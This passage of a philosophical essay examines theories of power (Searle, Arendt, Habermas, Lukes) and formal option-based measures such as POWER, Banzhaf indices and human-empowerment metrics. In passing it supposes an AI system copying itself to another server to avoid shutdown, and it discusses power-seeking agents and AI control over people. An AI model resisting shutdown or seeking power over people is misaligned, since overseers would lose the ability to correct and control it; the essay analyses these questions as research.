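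Searle argues that guns matter socially when an army, a police force or a revolutionary movement uses them, and that such groups need collective intentionality first. A lone man with a gun, he says, is likely to be among the least powerful members of a community. This is a good answer to the slogan that power grows out of the barrel of a gun. Searle also grants that a government needs a near monopoly on armed violence, and that Hitler and Stalin had to maintain acceptance through rewards, punishments and terror.

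However, this answer shows only that the people with the guns must accept one another's ranks. *Collective Intentionality and Causal Powers* argues more generally that only some powers of social entities depend on collective intentionality. An army can destroy a town as long as its soldiers obey their officers, whatever the residents think of them.

Searle's claim about political power is partly true by definition, because he doesn't count rule by force alone as political. If residents stop recognising an occupier, it can lose its political power in his sense and still use force to keep them in their houses at night.

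### Whether a machine could hold an office

Suppose a legislature replaces Lind with an AI system and declares that its decisions count as rulings of the court. Under Searle's formula, the AI system has the authority to decide cases if people accept that it does. It doesn't need a mind to have a status function, since a banknote has one without a mind. A corporation can own property and owe money although, as Searle puts it, it has no physical reality at all. Its buildings and employees are physical, but in his view the corporation does not consist of them.

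The comparison between computers and corporations is limited, because duties work by giving somebody a reason to act. When a corporation owes money, someone in its accounts department recognises the debt and pays it, but on Searle's view a computer can't recognise a reason.

A review of Searle's *Freedom and Neurobiology* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes the "gap" he finds in human action. Our reasons don't cause our decisions outright, and even after deciding, we still have to start acting and keep going. A sense of duty can make a difference only to someone who could have done otherwise. If a program's output simply follows from its input, the program has no such gap, so a duty couldn't affect what it does.

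Searle also made a more direct argument about motivation in *What Your Computer Can't Know*, his October 2014 review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in The New York Review of Books. A commenter quotes the review in Forumite's online discussion *Searle vs Bostrom* (2022). Searle grants that a computer that flies planes or wins at chess only needs to behave appropriately. But if we fear that a malicious superintelligence will destroy us, he argues, the malice has to be real, which he thinks requires consciousness.

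If Searle is right, an AI judge could have rights and even duties, but its duties could never move it to act, so people would have to make sure it fulfilled them. By his definition, it couldn't have power over anyone, because it couldn't do anything intentionally. Yet the defendant would still be in prison because of its ruling, and if neither the legislators nor the operators had foreseen that ruling, it would be hard to name anyone who had intentionally exercised power over him.

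The same commenter quotes a reply by the philosopher David Chalmers, who proposes in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* to measure intelligence entirely by behaviour for the purposes of the argument. Chalmers argues that systems with apparently superintelligent outputs will transform the world whether or not they are conscious. The commenter adds that Searle's argument relies on comparing human thought with a spell-checking program, which doesn't show that computers could never have psychological states.

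Chalmers's reply is convincing about danger, because a system that copies itself to another server to avoid shutdown causes its operators the same trouble whether or not it really wants to survive. Searle's view has more force about holding office, because an oath is supposed to bind a judge even when breaking it would suit her. But people can test for that too, by checking whether a system keeps to its duties when breaking them would serve its goal and it has no reason to expect a penalty.

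One can therefore keep Searle's account of offices and loosen his definition of power over others. If "intentionally" requires only that a system chooses its actions because of how it expects people to respond, a machine can have power over people. It could still lose an office the way Lind did. If the police stop carrying out the AI judge's rulings, it will keep its computing capacity but be unable to send anyone to prison.

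## Arendt: power as people acting together

On Searle's account, a single person can have power. Lind's authority as a judge depends on other people accepting it, but the authority is hers. The political theorist Hannah Arendt argues instead, in *On Violence* (1970), that power always belongs to a group. Someone who is "in power" acts in the group's name, and can do so only while its members stay together and support her.

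Arendt wrote at the end of the 1960s, when students in many countries were rebelling and parts of the left had begun to praise violence. She found that thinkers with little else in common, from Max Weber to Mao Zedong, equated power with making others obey. She objected that if they were right, nobody could have more power than a person with a gun, and it would be hard to say how a police officer's order differs from a robber's.

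### Five things people call power

Arendt separates five things that political scientists often treat as one:

- Power is the human ability to act in concert, her phrase for the joint action of a group. It lasts only while the group keeps together.
- Strength is a quality of a single person or thing, such as a weightlifter's muscles. Enough people together can overpower even the strongest individual.
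- Force is the energy that physical or social movements release, as in "the forces of nature".
- Authority is what a person or an office has when people obey without question, so that threats and arguments are both unnecessary. A father can lose it by beating his child, and also by starting to argue with him.
- Violence relies on implements. Weapons multiply a person's natural strength, and the most advanced ones can replace it.

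Her main example is the student protest at the University of California, Berkeley. The university's officials had lost their authority because many students no longer respected them. The students, who far outnumbered everyone else on campus, gained power by acting together. The officials turned to violence to break that power, and on one occasion Guardsmen in gas masks stopped people from leaving while gas spread over the campus. The example extends to the other two terms. A student who broke through the Guardsmen's line alone would have shown strength, and a wind that blew the gas back at them would have been a force.

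Arendt grants that power, authority and violence usually occur together. Organised power often looks like authority, because no society could function if people questioned every instruction. In January 1969 the doors of a New York subway train failed, and the passengers refused when the staff asked them to get out. The line stopped for four hours, affecting more than fifty thousand people, because the passengers no longer accepted the staff's word as a reason to move. Authority is the closest of Arendt's five terms to Searle's deontic power, since both depend on recognition.

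From these definitions, Arendt argues that a ruler's commands work only while enough people support the ruler, and that violence can destroy that support but can't create it.

### Whether power always belongs to a group

Arendt explains how one person can prevail over hundreds even though, in her account, only groups have power. She mentions a then-recent case at a German university in which one protester disrupted a class of several hundred students. She argues that the majority refused to use its power. Nobody would do more for the lecture than vote for it, and the amused onlookers became the protester's "latent ally". For contrast, she asks us to imagine a few unarmed Jews trying to disrupt an anti-Semitic professor's lecture in Germany before Hitler, where the audience would not have just looked on.

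The comparison shows how much depends on the audience, but it doesn't show that onlookers are allies. Each student may have wanted the protester to leave but not wanted to be the only one to stand up. By Arendt's own definition, such an audience has no power it could refuse to use, because its members aren't acting in concert. And if every passive majority counts as an ally of whoever prevails, no case could count against her claim.

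Her books also seem to disagree about whether power needs numbers. *On Violence* holds that it always does. In *The Human Condition* (1958) she writes that power is to an astonishing degree independent of numbers, since a small but well-organised group can rule a large empire almost indefinitely. Both statements can be true if we count only the people who act together. Ten thousand organised officials and soldiers may then have more power than ten million subjects who never meet. But on this reading a ruler doesn't need to win over the majority, only to keep it from organising. Arendt credits Montesquieu with seeing that tyranny rests on the isolation of the tyrant from his subjects and of the subjects from one another.

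### Why commands need support

Governments have always had far better weapons than the people who rise up against them, yet revolutions sometimes succeed, at least for a time. Arendt argues from this that weapons do not decide the outcome, because a government's superiority lasts only as long as soldiers and police are prepared to use their weapons for it. When they no longer are, the weapons change hands, as happened within a few hours in the Hungarian revolution of 1956.

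Her other case is France in May 1968. Students who had meant only to challenge the university system found the whole government close to collapse. President de Gaulle travelled to Germany to see General Massu and other commanders of the French troops there. In Arendt's reading, he went to ask for their support because commands were not enough, and he won it by making concessions.

Both cases are good evidence that a government needs its armed forces on its side, but weaker evidence for her broader statement that civil obedience is only the outward sign of support and consent. She says herself that a robber with a knife can count on obedience, and his victim doesn't support him. A citizen who obeys a regime because the police will come for him may be in much the same position. The police officers are not in that position, at least if there are enough of them to refuse together.

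Arendt comes close to this narrower claim when she discusses the worst regimes. Even a tyrant needs helpers, she writes, though perhaps not many, and a totalitarian ruler who governs by torture needs secret police and informers. Slaves always outnumbered their master, who prevailed because he could rely on the organised solidarity of the other masters, not because he had a whip. Power in her sense can therefore be the basis of terrible rule, as long as the people acting together are the oppressors.

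### What violence can and can't do

Arendt calls "All against One" the extreme form of power and "One against All" the extreme form of violence. "One against All" is impossible without instruments. She concludes that power and violence are opposites, and that violence can destroy power but is "utterly incapable of creating it".

Arendt's example of a nearly pure confrontation between violence and power is Czechoslovakia in 1968, where unarmed people faced Russian tanks. She thought domination would be difficult there but not impossible. Invaders usually try to set up a friendly local government at once, because they need some of the population to cooperate.

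Later events support Arendt only in part. In April 1969 Gustáv Husák replaced the reformer Alexander Dubček as party leader, and the Communist Party stayed in control until 1989. The Soviet Union did need Czechoslovak officials and police to run the country, but the invasion determined which Czechoslovaks could go on organising. Even if violence is never itself cooperation, it can determine whose cooperation survives. Arendt's claim that violence cannot create power holds only if "creating" power excludes this.

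Arendt also considers the idea that people who fight side by side form a new community. She accepts that collective violence produces strong feelings of brotherhood, but holds that no human bond is more short-lived than this one, because it depends on immediate danger. Algeria's National Liberation Front, which fought France from 1954 to 1962 and then governed for decades, is a difficult case for her. She could answer that its members' organisation lasted and the excitement of combat did not, but they had organised in order to fight.

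Arendt accepts that violence can defeat power. She writes that Gandhi's nonviolent campaign succeeded against Britain but would have ended in massacre and submission against Stalin's Russia or Hitler's Germany. In *Violence*, Bernstein recalls an exception that Arendt described elsewhere, the effective open opposition to the deportation of Jews in German-occupied Denmark. By her account, some of the German officials there stopped carrying out their orders reliably, and most of Denmark's Jews escaped to Sweden. Her prediction about Hitler's Germany therefore depends on whether the people who have to carry out the violence can waver.

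When violence does win, Arendt thinks the winner loses power. Her extreme case is terror, meaning a regime that has destroyed all power and goes on ruling by violence. It breaks up every organised group, and anyone may turn out to be an informer. Eventually it also turns on its own supporters, since their ability to act together is a threat too. She thought that Stalin's officials gave up his methods because they saw that continuing them would paralyse the whole country, not because they feared an uprising.

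### Why power is neither a means nor a stock

Violence is a means, so it needs an end that justifies it. Power, Arendt says, is "an end in itself". She accepts that governments use their power to achieve things, but argues that a group has to exist before it can have aims, and that it normally outlasts them. Suppose the residents of a street organise to stop a library from closing. They succeed, keep meeting and eventually start a school, which none of them had thought of before. Their ability to act together can't be a means to the school in the way a hammer is a means to a shelf, because they would never have had that goal without it.

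The earlier book takes the idea from Aristotle's remarks about activities such as flute-playing. A flute-maker's work leaves a flute behind, but the point of playing is the performance. *The Power of the People* (2012), an essay published by the Hannah Arendt Center, applies this to politics. A political achievement such as a constitution lasts only if people go on supporting it. It consists of the same support that brought it about, so means and end can't be separated.

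Arendt also writes that people can't store power for emergencies, as they can store weapons. It appears when people act together and vanishes when they disperse. People can also divide power without reducing it. If an army splits 100 rifles between two units, neither has 100, but two branches of government that check each other may be able to do more together than one could alone, provided they don't block each other completely. William Dixon explains in the Hannah Arendt Center's *When Power is Lost* (2013) that power can survive a night when everybody has gone home because laws, habits and institutions hold the group together until its members meet again.

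The formal measures don't treat power as a stock either, so this alone doesn't rule out a definition by retained options. Dana's friends lost POWER when she started to insist on anchovies, although they kept their money and skills. Arendt's warning about storing power therefore applies to people who equate power with money or weapons, and much less to Turner and colleagues.

Arendt's account conflicts with Tarsney's definition over who has power. Tarsney's definition gives each of the deferential friends absolute power over the pizza, whereas for Arendt none of them has any power alone. Her account also conflicts with POWER over goals, because POWER leaves out a group's ability to arrive at goals that nobody had before.

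Arendt's and Tarsney's definitions conflict most over absolute power, where the prediction that agents will seek power is safest. Arendt argues that the existence of other people is both the only limit on human power and a condition of it, so anyone who strives for omnipotence is trying to destroy what makes power possible. An agent that could bring about any outcome because nobody was left to object would have the most power possible by Tarsney's definition and none by Arendt's.

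She also distinguishes what people can do from what they can both do and agree that they want to do. In her example, the United States could send people to the Moon but seemed unable to end a disastrous war in one of the world's smallest countries. If power has anything to do with a common will, she writes, then American power had become impotent. A formal measure normally leaves out this difficulty because it is based on the assumption that the agent can make up its mind.

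Arendt's account nevertheless sounds like a definition by options in one respect. She says that power is always a "power potential", and notes that the Greek *dynamis*, the Latin *potentia* and the German *Macht* all suggest possibility. But she also says that power exists only when people actualise it, which seems to contradict a definition by options.

Markell (2011), in *Power, Arrest, Dispersal*, argues that power in Arendt's sense outlasts the act that creates it, although it isn't a capacity people have before they act. It disappears only when they disperse, so it is what keeps them together after they first act. His examples, both from 2011, are the protests in Cairo's Tahrir Square and the Occupy camp in New York. The crowd in Cairo stayed longer than observers expected, long enough to have to organise food and waste disposal.

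On Markell's reading, a city's bus drivers who have never discussed a strike have no power yet. If they hold a successful one-day strike, then go back to work but keep meeting, and the mayor starts consulting them before changing the timetable, they have power even while driving buses as usual. An option-based definition can also imply that they have power after the strike, because they could strike again. It may even imply that they have none before it, as long as it is applied to each driver separately, since nobody can hold a strike alone. The two accounts conflict when all the drivers are treated as one agent with a strike among its options. Arendt would object that such an agent exists only once the drivers have come together.

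### Robot soldiers

Early in *On Violence*, Arendt cites a prediction by the engineer M. W. Thring that robot soldiers would make human ones obsolete "within a very few years". She later writes that no government has ever rested on violence alone, and that only robot soldiers could change this. In her account, they would eliminate the human factor, and one man could then conceivably destroy whomever he pleased by pushing a button.

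This is a large concession. It leaves her definition of power intact, since the man with the button would have violence at his disposal and still no power, but it limits her claim that every ruler needs supporters to cases where people have to carry and fire the weapons. The claim has been true so far, but a machine could make it false. The distinction between power and violence would then still be correct, but it would no longer be a reason to expect that a regime without support must fall.

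The man would still face some limits. In the earlier book Arendt remarks that nobody can rule over dead men, so he would have to threaten people more often than kill them. Threats could get him obedience, which she says violence produces better than anything else, but not willing cooperation. Her account of Stalin's officials suggests that a country stops functioning without that cooperation. This is a problem for a ruler only if he needs people's work, so it would matter much less if machines also grew the food and ran the power stations.

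The condition that robots "eliminate the human factor" is also hard to meet. As long as technicians have to repair the robots, they can refuse, so the ruler still needs their support, even if an army's is no longer necessary. The concession therefore applies by degrees, because each task that machines take over leaves fewer people who could waver, as the German officials in Denmark did.

Two writers have applied the passage to AI. Berkowitz (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Total Domination*, takes it to mean that AI and drones would greatly help authoritarian regimes that rely on violence. Conor McGlynn, writing in Compact in 2026 after two apparent attempts on the life of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, focuses more on people who oppose AI. He uses Arendt to argue that such attacks won't give them any power, and cites robot soldiers as the one case in which violence could sustain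 a ruler indefinitely. Like Arendt, he imagines a human at the button. Neither of them discusses machines that pursue their own goals.

### What Habermas and Lukes find missing

In *Hannah Arendt's Communications Concept of Power* (1977), the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas praised Arendt's account of where power comes from. Arendt starts from people who reach agreement without coercion, whereas Weber starts from one person's will. But Habermas thought she left out much of politics.

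He argued that her theory has no place for strategic action, in which people treat others as obstacles to their own success or instruments for achieving it. She regards such action as unpolitical, with warfare as the typical case. But parties compete for office, and whoever wins uses the office against opponents. Her theory explains where power comes from, but not how people get it or what they do with it.

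Arendt's defenders reply that Habermas makes her politics sound too harmonious. Kenney (1991), in *Habermas y el concepto de poder en la obra de Arendt*, argues that he fundamentally misunderstands her concept of power. *Towards an Analytic of Violence* cites the political theorist Dana Villa, who notes that Arendt often describes power in terms of contest, not consensus. Arendt also says outright that governments use power for their purposes. This answers the charge that she denies strategic action, but she still says little about how such action works.

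Habermas's other objection concerns domination without visible violence. Social conditions can keep certain questions from coming up, so that people sincerely agree to arrangements that harm them. Suppose the workers in a company town have never heard of a union and cheerfully help the owner run the place. They act in concert and nobody threatens them, so their cooperation looks like power on Arendt's definition.

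Arendt does recognise one kind of domination without a dominator, which is bureaucracy. She calls it "rule by Nobody" and considers it a tyranny because citizens find no one to argue with and lose the ability to act. That covers people who notice that they are powerless, but the workers in the company town don't notice. To account for them, she would need a way to tell free agreement from agreement that rests on ignorance, and she doesn't supply one.

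Habermas also complained that Arendt relies on the old idea of a social contract to explain how a group stays together. Jeffrey Champlin, in the Hannah Arendt Center's *Habermas on Arendt's Conception of Power* (2013), replies that her model is the promise. People who make promises to each other can rely on one another for a while and remain free to make new promises, so the model doesn't require a founding agreement that binds them permanently.

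Habermas later built Arendt's idea into his own theory of democracy. Jeffrey Flynn explains in *Communicative Power in Habermas's Theory of Democracy* that Habermas distinguishes the communicative power that citizens generate in free discussion from the administrative power of the state and from social power, the ability of privileged interests to get their way. Law is supposed to turn communicative power into administrative power and keep social power out. Habermas repairs Arendt's omission of strategic power by giving it names of its own, but he gives up her claim that only joint action counts as power.

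Lukes (2005), in *Power*, objects more bluntly that defining power as something people have together leaves out power over others. The definition therefore omits what he sees as the main reason for studying power, which is to find out how some people get others to comply. He is especially interested in cases without open conflict. Social Theory Applied's *Social Theory and the Problem of Power* (2013) quotes him asking whether it isn't the supreme exercise of power to give other people the desires you want them to have. The company town would be a good example of this.

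The reply is that Arendt renames these things without denying them. She writes at length about domination, command, terror and slavery, and her masters have power among themselves that they use to hold others down. Lukes has also moved towards her, admitting in the second edition that the first was wrong to treat domination as the whole of power. But the renaming can mislead. Someone might reason that an AI system could never gain power over people because nobody would support it. That would be right in Arendt's sense of the word, but it wouldn't make people living under the system's control any better off.

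In *The Power of Feminist Theory* (1999), Amy Allen keeps the concepts of power-over and power-to and uses Arendt to add a third, power-with, which she defines as a group's ability to act together to attain shared ends. She needs it to explain how members of a movement can be united without all being alike. If a group's power comes from what its members do together and promise each other, then women of different classes and backgrounds can form a movement without first agreeing on what all women have in common.

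Allen's version is easier to combine with a formal account, because "shared ends" brings back the goals that Arendt had kept out of the definition. One can ask which ends a movement could achieve if its members acted together, and compare them with what each member could achieve alone. The street whose residents saved their library and then started a school would score well for saving the library, but the school would count only if someone had included it among the ends being assessed.

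## Modelling rights and joint action as options

Searle and Arendt both trace power to what other people do, whereas the standard option-based model has only one chooser. The model may still capture much of what they describe. One can test how much by modelling an office, a vote and a strike, and recording what the modeller has to specify by hand.

### A judge whom people may ignore

Suppose Lind, the judge, has to close a case. If the police and the prison carry out her decision, she can fine the defendant, imprison him or acquit him. If they ignore her, the case lapses whatever she decides. All four outcomes are permanent and have independent rewards, uniform between 0 and 1. By the k/(k + 1) formula, a choice of three outcomes gives a POWER of 3/4, and a single outcome gives 1/2. If people obey her with probability q, then

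POWER = 3q/4 + (1 − q)/2

This is 0.725 at q = 0.9 and 0.55 at q = 0.2. Empowerment falls more steeply, from 1.43 bits to 0.32.

Both measures therefore reflect Lind's loss of options when people stop recognising her. But a faulty phone line that loses eight orders out of ten would also give 0.55. Lind's loss is caused by other people, whom the model represents only through the number q. This matters for restoring her power, because a technician can fix a phone line but not a loss of recognition.

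If one scandalous ruling would turn the police against Lind, a modeller can treat "trusted" and "distrusted" as separate states, with the ruling moving her from q = 0.9 to q = 0.2. For most goals, a patient judge with many cases ahead of her would then avoid the scandal. The modeller still has to know beforehand that the police would react this way.

The model also does not represent permission. The rules forbid Lind to hear her brother's case, but if the police would carry out her ruling in it as readily as any other, she has the same POWER there as in other cases.

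### Signatures that count as warrants

In 1996 Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot proposed a logic for something that q leaves out, which is how a person's act comes to have an institutional result. They write "counts as" as an arrow, ⇒ₛ, where s is the institution. Lind's power to issue warrants then looks like this:

E(Lind, form signed) ⇒ₛ E(Lind, warrant issued)

E(Lind, A) means that Lind brings A about. The line means that when she brings about a signed form, this counts in the court as her issuing a warrant.

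The arrow means "counts as", not "causes". Ink counts as a warrant only under a rule, whereas a match causes a fire whatever people think of it. Herzig, Lorini and Troquard's *A dynamic logic of institutional actions* separates causing from counting-as and adds a way to express that an agent plays a certain role. A burglar who signs the same form produces the same ink but issues no warrant, because he doesn't have the role.

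The arrow lets us conclude only that a warrant officially exists, not that anyone searches the house. Lind's power depends on two links, from signature to warrant and from warrant to search. Dismissing her breaks the first link, and a police mutiny breaks the second. If 95 percent of her forms are valid and the police act on 90 percent of valid warrants, q is 0.855, but that number alone doesn't show which link is weaker.

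Permission can be expressed in a separate statement. One can state without contradiction that Lind's ruling in her brother's case counts as a ruling and that the rules forbid her to make it. The logic therefore distinguishes what an official can do from what she is permitted to do. Neither POWER nor Searle's term "deontic power" makes this distinction.

But it takes the rules as given, so every inference would still be valid if the rules were those of a court that nobody recognises any more.

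### Why anyone follows the rule

Guala and Hindriks (2014), in *A Unified Social Ontology*, try to explain where such rules come from. In their example, two peoples they call the Nuer and the Dinka graze cattle on opposite sides of a river. The river dries up, and both can reach every patch of land. If both graze the same patch, they fight and each gets 0. If only one grazes it, that one gets 2 and the other gets 1. If neither does, each gets 1.

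If each side tosses its own coin to decide whether to graze, both average 1, which is no better than never grazing. If they instead follow a single public coin toss, with the Nuer grazing on heads and the Dinka on tails, both average 1.5. Neither side gains by disobeying the coin as long as the other follows it, so game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium. The dry riverbed can replace the coin, with the Nuer grazing north of it and the Dinka south. Herders see this arrangement as a rule, while an outside observer sees a stable pattern of behaviour, which is why Hindriks and Guala (2015), in *Institutions, rules, and equilibria*, call institutions rules in equilibrium.

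Searle would say that the land in the north counts as Nuer property. Guala and Hindriks divide this into two statements, "if land lies north of the riverbed, it is Nuer property" and "if land is Nuer property, only the Nuer graze it". Leaving out the middle term, "Nuer property", gives "if land lies north of the riverbed, only the Nuer graze it". They conclude that the word "property" is a useful abbreviation, but that people can have the institution without the word.

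The same can be done with Lind's office. "Whoever has taken the oath is a judge" and "the police carry out a judge's orders" combine into "the police carry out the orders of whoever has taken the oath". This combined statement describes behaviour, and the first model already includes it as q. An option-based model with accurate probabilities leaves out little more than an institution's vocabulary if Guala and Hindriks are right, but it leaves out the rights themselves if Searle is right.

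Searle answers that the two grazing strategies are instructions, and that no set of instructions amounts to a right. An owner is free to graze her land, plough it, rent it out or let the grass grow. Guala and Hindriks agree that real property works like this, and they model the normative part as a cost, δ, that a person bears for breaking a norm.

Suppose two police officers have to make an arrest together. If both do their part, each gets 2. If one leaves the work to the other, he gets 3 and his colleague gets 0. If both shirk, each gets 1. Without a norm, each officer does better by shirking whatever the other does. Now suppose each has a duty to do his part if the other does, and breaking it lowers his payoff by δ. An officer who shirks while his colleague works then gets 3 − δ, so if δ is at least 1, two officers who both do their part have no reason to stop. But two officers who both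 shirk have no reason to stop either, so the duty doesn't guarantee that they will do their part.

Guala and Hindriks deliberately leave open whether the cost comes from conscience, other people's resentment or punishment. Searle objects that obligations don't work this way. People drive on the right only because everyone else does, but someone who has made a promise ought to keep it even if most people break theirs.

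The model can represent part of Searle's view. Suppose that breaking the duty lowers an officer's payoff by δ = 1.5, whether or not his colleague works. If the colleague works, the officer gets 2 for working and 1.5 for shirking. If the colleague shirks, the officer gets 0 for working and −0.5 for shirking. He does better by working in both cases, so it is no longer an equilibrium for both to shirk. Searle would still object that the model counts a recognised duty as part of the officer's payoff, whereas he takes it to be a desire-independent reason.

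Knowing q is enough to work out what Lind can do this week, but the kind of duty matters when conditions change. Two courts might both have q = 0.9 today, one because each officer sees the others obeying and the other because the officers think they owe the court obedience. A false rumour that everyone has stopped obeying could ruin the first court but barely harm the second. An option-based model can represent this difference, provided someone has found out which kind of court it is.

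Economists also disagree about which part is basic. Binmore (2015), in *Institutions, rules and equilibria*, holds that the equilibrium is fundamental. Hodgson (2015), in *On defining institutions*, replies that defining institutions is a different task from analysing them, and that behavioural outcomes such as equilibria are a poor basis for a definition. Lind's court at q = 0.2 supports Hodgson's view. People ignore four in five of its orders, so its rules hardly describe a stable pattern of obedience, but it is still a court with rules that people can look up.

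### Votes and quotas

In a parliament, the rule itself settles much of who can do what. Take three parties with 50, 49 and 1 seats and a quota of 51 votes for passing a bill. The Banzhaf index, named after the American lawyer John Banzhaf, measures each party's power in three steps:

1. List every group of parties with enough seats to pass a bill. There are three, namely 50 + 49, 50 + 1, and all three parties together.
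2. For each party, count the groups that would fall short without it. The largest party is critical in all three groups. Each of the others is critical in one, its two-party group with the largest.
3. Divide each count by the total, which is 5.

The indices are 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5, so the party with one seat has as much voting power as the party with 49. If the parliament raises the quota from 51 to 52, the party with one seat keeps its seat and its voters but can no longer turn a losing coalition into a winning one, and the indices become 1/2, 1/2 and 0.

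In 1964 the six members of the Board of Supervisors in Nassau County, New York, had 31, 31, 28, 21, 2 and 2 votes, and a motion needed 58 to pass. Any two of the three members with the most votes could pass a motion, and no motion could pass without at least two of them. The member with 21 votes therefore had no voting power, and neither did the two members with 2 votes each.

The count behind the index translates directly into options. If each of the other parties is equally likely to vote for or against a bill, the largest party decides the result with probability 3/4 and each of the others with probability 1/4. A party that decides can choose between two outcomes, which gives a POWER of 2/3, while a party that doesn't decide has only one outcome available, which gives 1/2. The largest party's POWER is therefore 0.625, and the others have about 0.542 each.

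An option-based model handles voting rules better than any other kind of recognised power, because the rule specifies which acts produce which results. The model still relies on an outside assumption that the losers will accept the count, and it must also assume something about how the other parties vote. If the one-seat party always sides with the largest, the party with 49 seats never decides anything and its POWER falls to 1/2, but its Banzhaf index stays at 1/5 because the index measures only what the rule gives each party.

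### Ten workers and a strike

Suppose a factory has ten workers who care only about whether a strike succeeds, and it succeeds if at least seven take part. If exactly six others strike, a worker can choose between success and failure, so her POWER is 2/3. With any other number, she can't change the result, and her POWER is 1/2. If the ten workers act as one agent, they can choose either result, so their POWER is 2/3.

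Usually a worker doesn't know how many others will strike. In the table, each of them does so independently with the same probability.

| Chance that each worker strikes | Chance that the strike succeeds | One worker's POWER |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 17% | 0.527 |
| 67% | 56% | 0.546 |
| 90% | 99% | 0.507 |

A worker's POWER is highest when the result is in doubt. When the workforce is so united that the strike is almost certain to succeed, each worker's POWER is close to the minimum, because the others hardly need her. Arendt would say that the workers have the most power at that point. POWER correctly measures how much one worker can change by herself, but adding up or averaging workers' scores would be a bad way to assess a movement.

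Social choice theorists assign power to groups directly with an effectivity function, which lists the sets of outcomes that each possible coalition can guarantee. A coalition can guarantee a set of outcomes if its members have a joint plan that keeps the result inside that set, whatever everyone else does. In the factory, any seven workers can guarantee that the strike succeeds, and any four can guarantee that it fails by staying at work. A group of five can therefore prevent a strike but can't win one, and a group of three can guarantee neither.

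An effectivity function requires no goals, and it doesn't depend on guesses about outsiders because the plan has to work whatever they do. Like Arendt, it attributes the power to win a strike to a group. But 176 different coalitions in this factory have seven or more members, and the function assigns the power to win to all of them, including seven people on different shifts who have never spoken. It describes what they could do if they coordinated, whereas Arendt wants to know what turns such a set of people into a group that acts in concert.

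Game theory can explain part of that. Suppose success is worth 3 to every worker, whether or not she took part, and striking costs 1 in lost pay. A worker who walks out alone loses 1 and achieves nothing. If exactly six others strike, joining them gains her 2. If all nine others strike, she does better to stay at work and keep her pay. If each worker either strikes or doesn't, there are two kinds of stable arrangement, one where nobody strikes and one where exactly seven do. A union's call to strike might move workers from the first to the second by making it common knowledge which seven should walk out, much like the public coin in the grazing story.

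If all ten workers have promised to strike, and breaking the promise would lower a worker's payoff by more than 1 through guilt or lost friends, all ten will walk out without needing to calculate what the others will do. This is close to Arendt's view that mutual promises hold a group together. But the model takes the promise and the penalty for breaking it as inputs, so it doesn't explain how the workers came to believe one another. It also fixes the value of success before they meet, so it can't represent a demand they first think of at the meeting.

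### Several agents with POWER

Researchers began to extend POWER to several agents in 2021. Stavrianos and Turner's definition, given in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, holds everyone else's strategy fixed and measures how well a player could then do, on average over her possible goals. Stavrianos uses the example of a team project. Your POWER is highest if your teammates carry out whatever you ask and lowest if they sabotage everything you try, and most teams are somewhere in between.

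In a constant-sum game, the players' rewards always add up to the same number, so one player's gain is a loss to the rest. The main theorem is that the players' POWER in such a game adds up to at least that number, and equals it only if they are in a Nash equilibrium, where nobody can do better by changing strategy alone.

Suppose two players each show heads or tails. The first gets 1 if the coins match, and the second gets 1 if they differ. If both always show heads, the first player wins, but the second could have won by showing tails. Each could get 1, so their POWER adds up to 2. If both choose at random with equal chances, neither can expect more than 1/2 whatever they do, so the total is 1. Stavrianos compares this with two beginners at chess, who both have the power to win because each makes mistakes that the other could exploit. As a player improves, she makes fewer of these mistakes,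 which lowers her opponent's POWER. Her own POWER doesn't change, because it depends on how her opponent plays.

Turner commented under the post that he had at first expected the total to always be constant. Another commenter found it rather obvious that better play leaves opponents less room, but became more interested once he understood the role of the fixed strategies.

Stavrianos also suspected that players with identical rewards would have as much total POWER as possible. *Game-theoretic Alignment in terms of Attainable Utility*, a follow-up from June 2021, reports only a partial result that POWER isn't scarce in such games. The factory example shows that identical rewards aren't enough to guarantee maximum total POWER. Suppose all ten workers want the same result, whatever it is, but everyone always stays at work. No worker can change the result alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium,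 and each worker has a POWER of 1/2, or 5 in total. If each could count on the others to do what she wanted, the total would be 6.67. The workers have no conflict, so the difference of 1.67 is due to a lack of coordination.

Holding other people's strategies fixed also makes a useful commitment look like a pure loss. Suppose someone would sell a used car for 5,000 dollars or more and the buyer would pay up to 10,000. If the buyer publicly binds himself to pay no more than 5,000, and the seller can verify this, he gives up options but gets the car for 5,000 because the seller can do no better. Fixing the seller's behaviour in advance leaves out this response to the commitment. Turner mentions a similar case, in which a driver in a game of chicken tears off his steering wheel so that the other driver has to swerve, but sets such cases aside as outside the project.

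In 2022 other researchers calculated POWER for pairs of agents that moved around small grids. Once the agents planned far enough ahead, one of them valued being able to trap the other in a dead-end corridor. Trapping it meant standing at the entrance and giving up its own freedom of movement, which in that case was worth more. The experiment shows how competition for options can arise between agents that nobody designed as enemies. But the experimenters specified the goals the agents planned with, so the experiment is not evidence about the goals of trained systems.

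### A measure of human power for machines to raise

More recent work measures the power of people. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose that an AI system should try to increase human power without ever guessing what any particular person wants. They take a list of goals that a person might have, estimate the probability V that she would reach each one, and calculate

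individual power = log₂ Σ V²

Squaring the probability of reaching each goal makes reliable options count for more. A person who can reach either of two goals for certain has 1 bit of power, while someone who can reach each of four goals half the time has log₂(4 · 1/4) = 0 bits.

With one goal for each of the four outcomes and no discounting, this gives Lind 1.29 bits at q = 0.9 and −0.40 bits at q = 0.2. It improves on POWER by deriving q from the robot's model of how each person behaves given her goals, habits, the social norms she follows and what she expects others to do. Lind's power would then follow from a model of how police officers behave. The norms themselves are still inputs, and Heitzig and Potham say that these parts of the model contain nearly all of its social meaning.

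A test of the idea used a small grid where a locked door separated a person from her goal. The robot treated every open cell as a place she might want to reach. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of her way. The method can therefore produce helpful behaviour in a simple case with one person and no institutions.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive a revised version from axioms. One axiom, which they call individualism, makes the power of a population depend only on the power of each individual in it. In a footnote, they mention the alternative of measuring what every group could achieve for its collective goals. They say they have not studied people's ability to influence the power of others, which is the main subject of theorists such as Lukes.

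In the factory example, individualism leaves out the power workers would have by acting together. Suppose that half of all possible goals favour the strike and half oppose it, and that each worker acts on her own goal. A worker who wants the strike to succeed gets that outcome with probability 0.25, and one who wants it to fail gets that outcome with probability 0.91. By the 2025 formula, each worker's power is −0.16 bits, while the group would have 1 bit if it acted as one.

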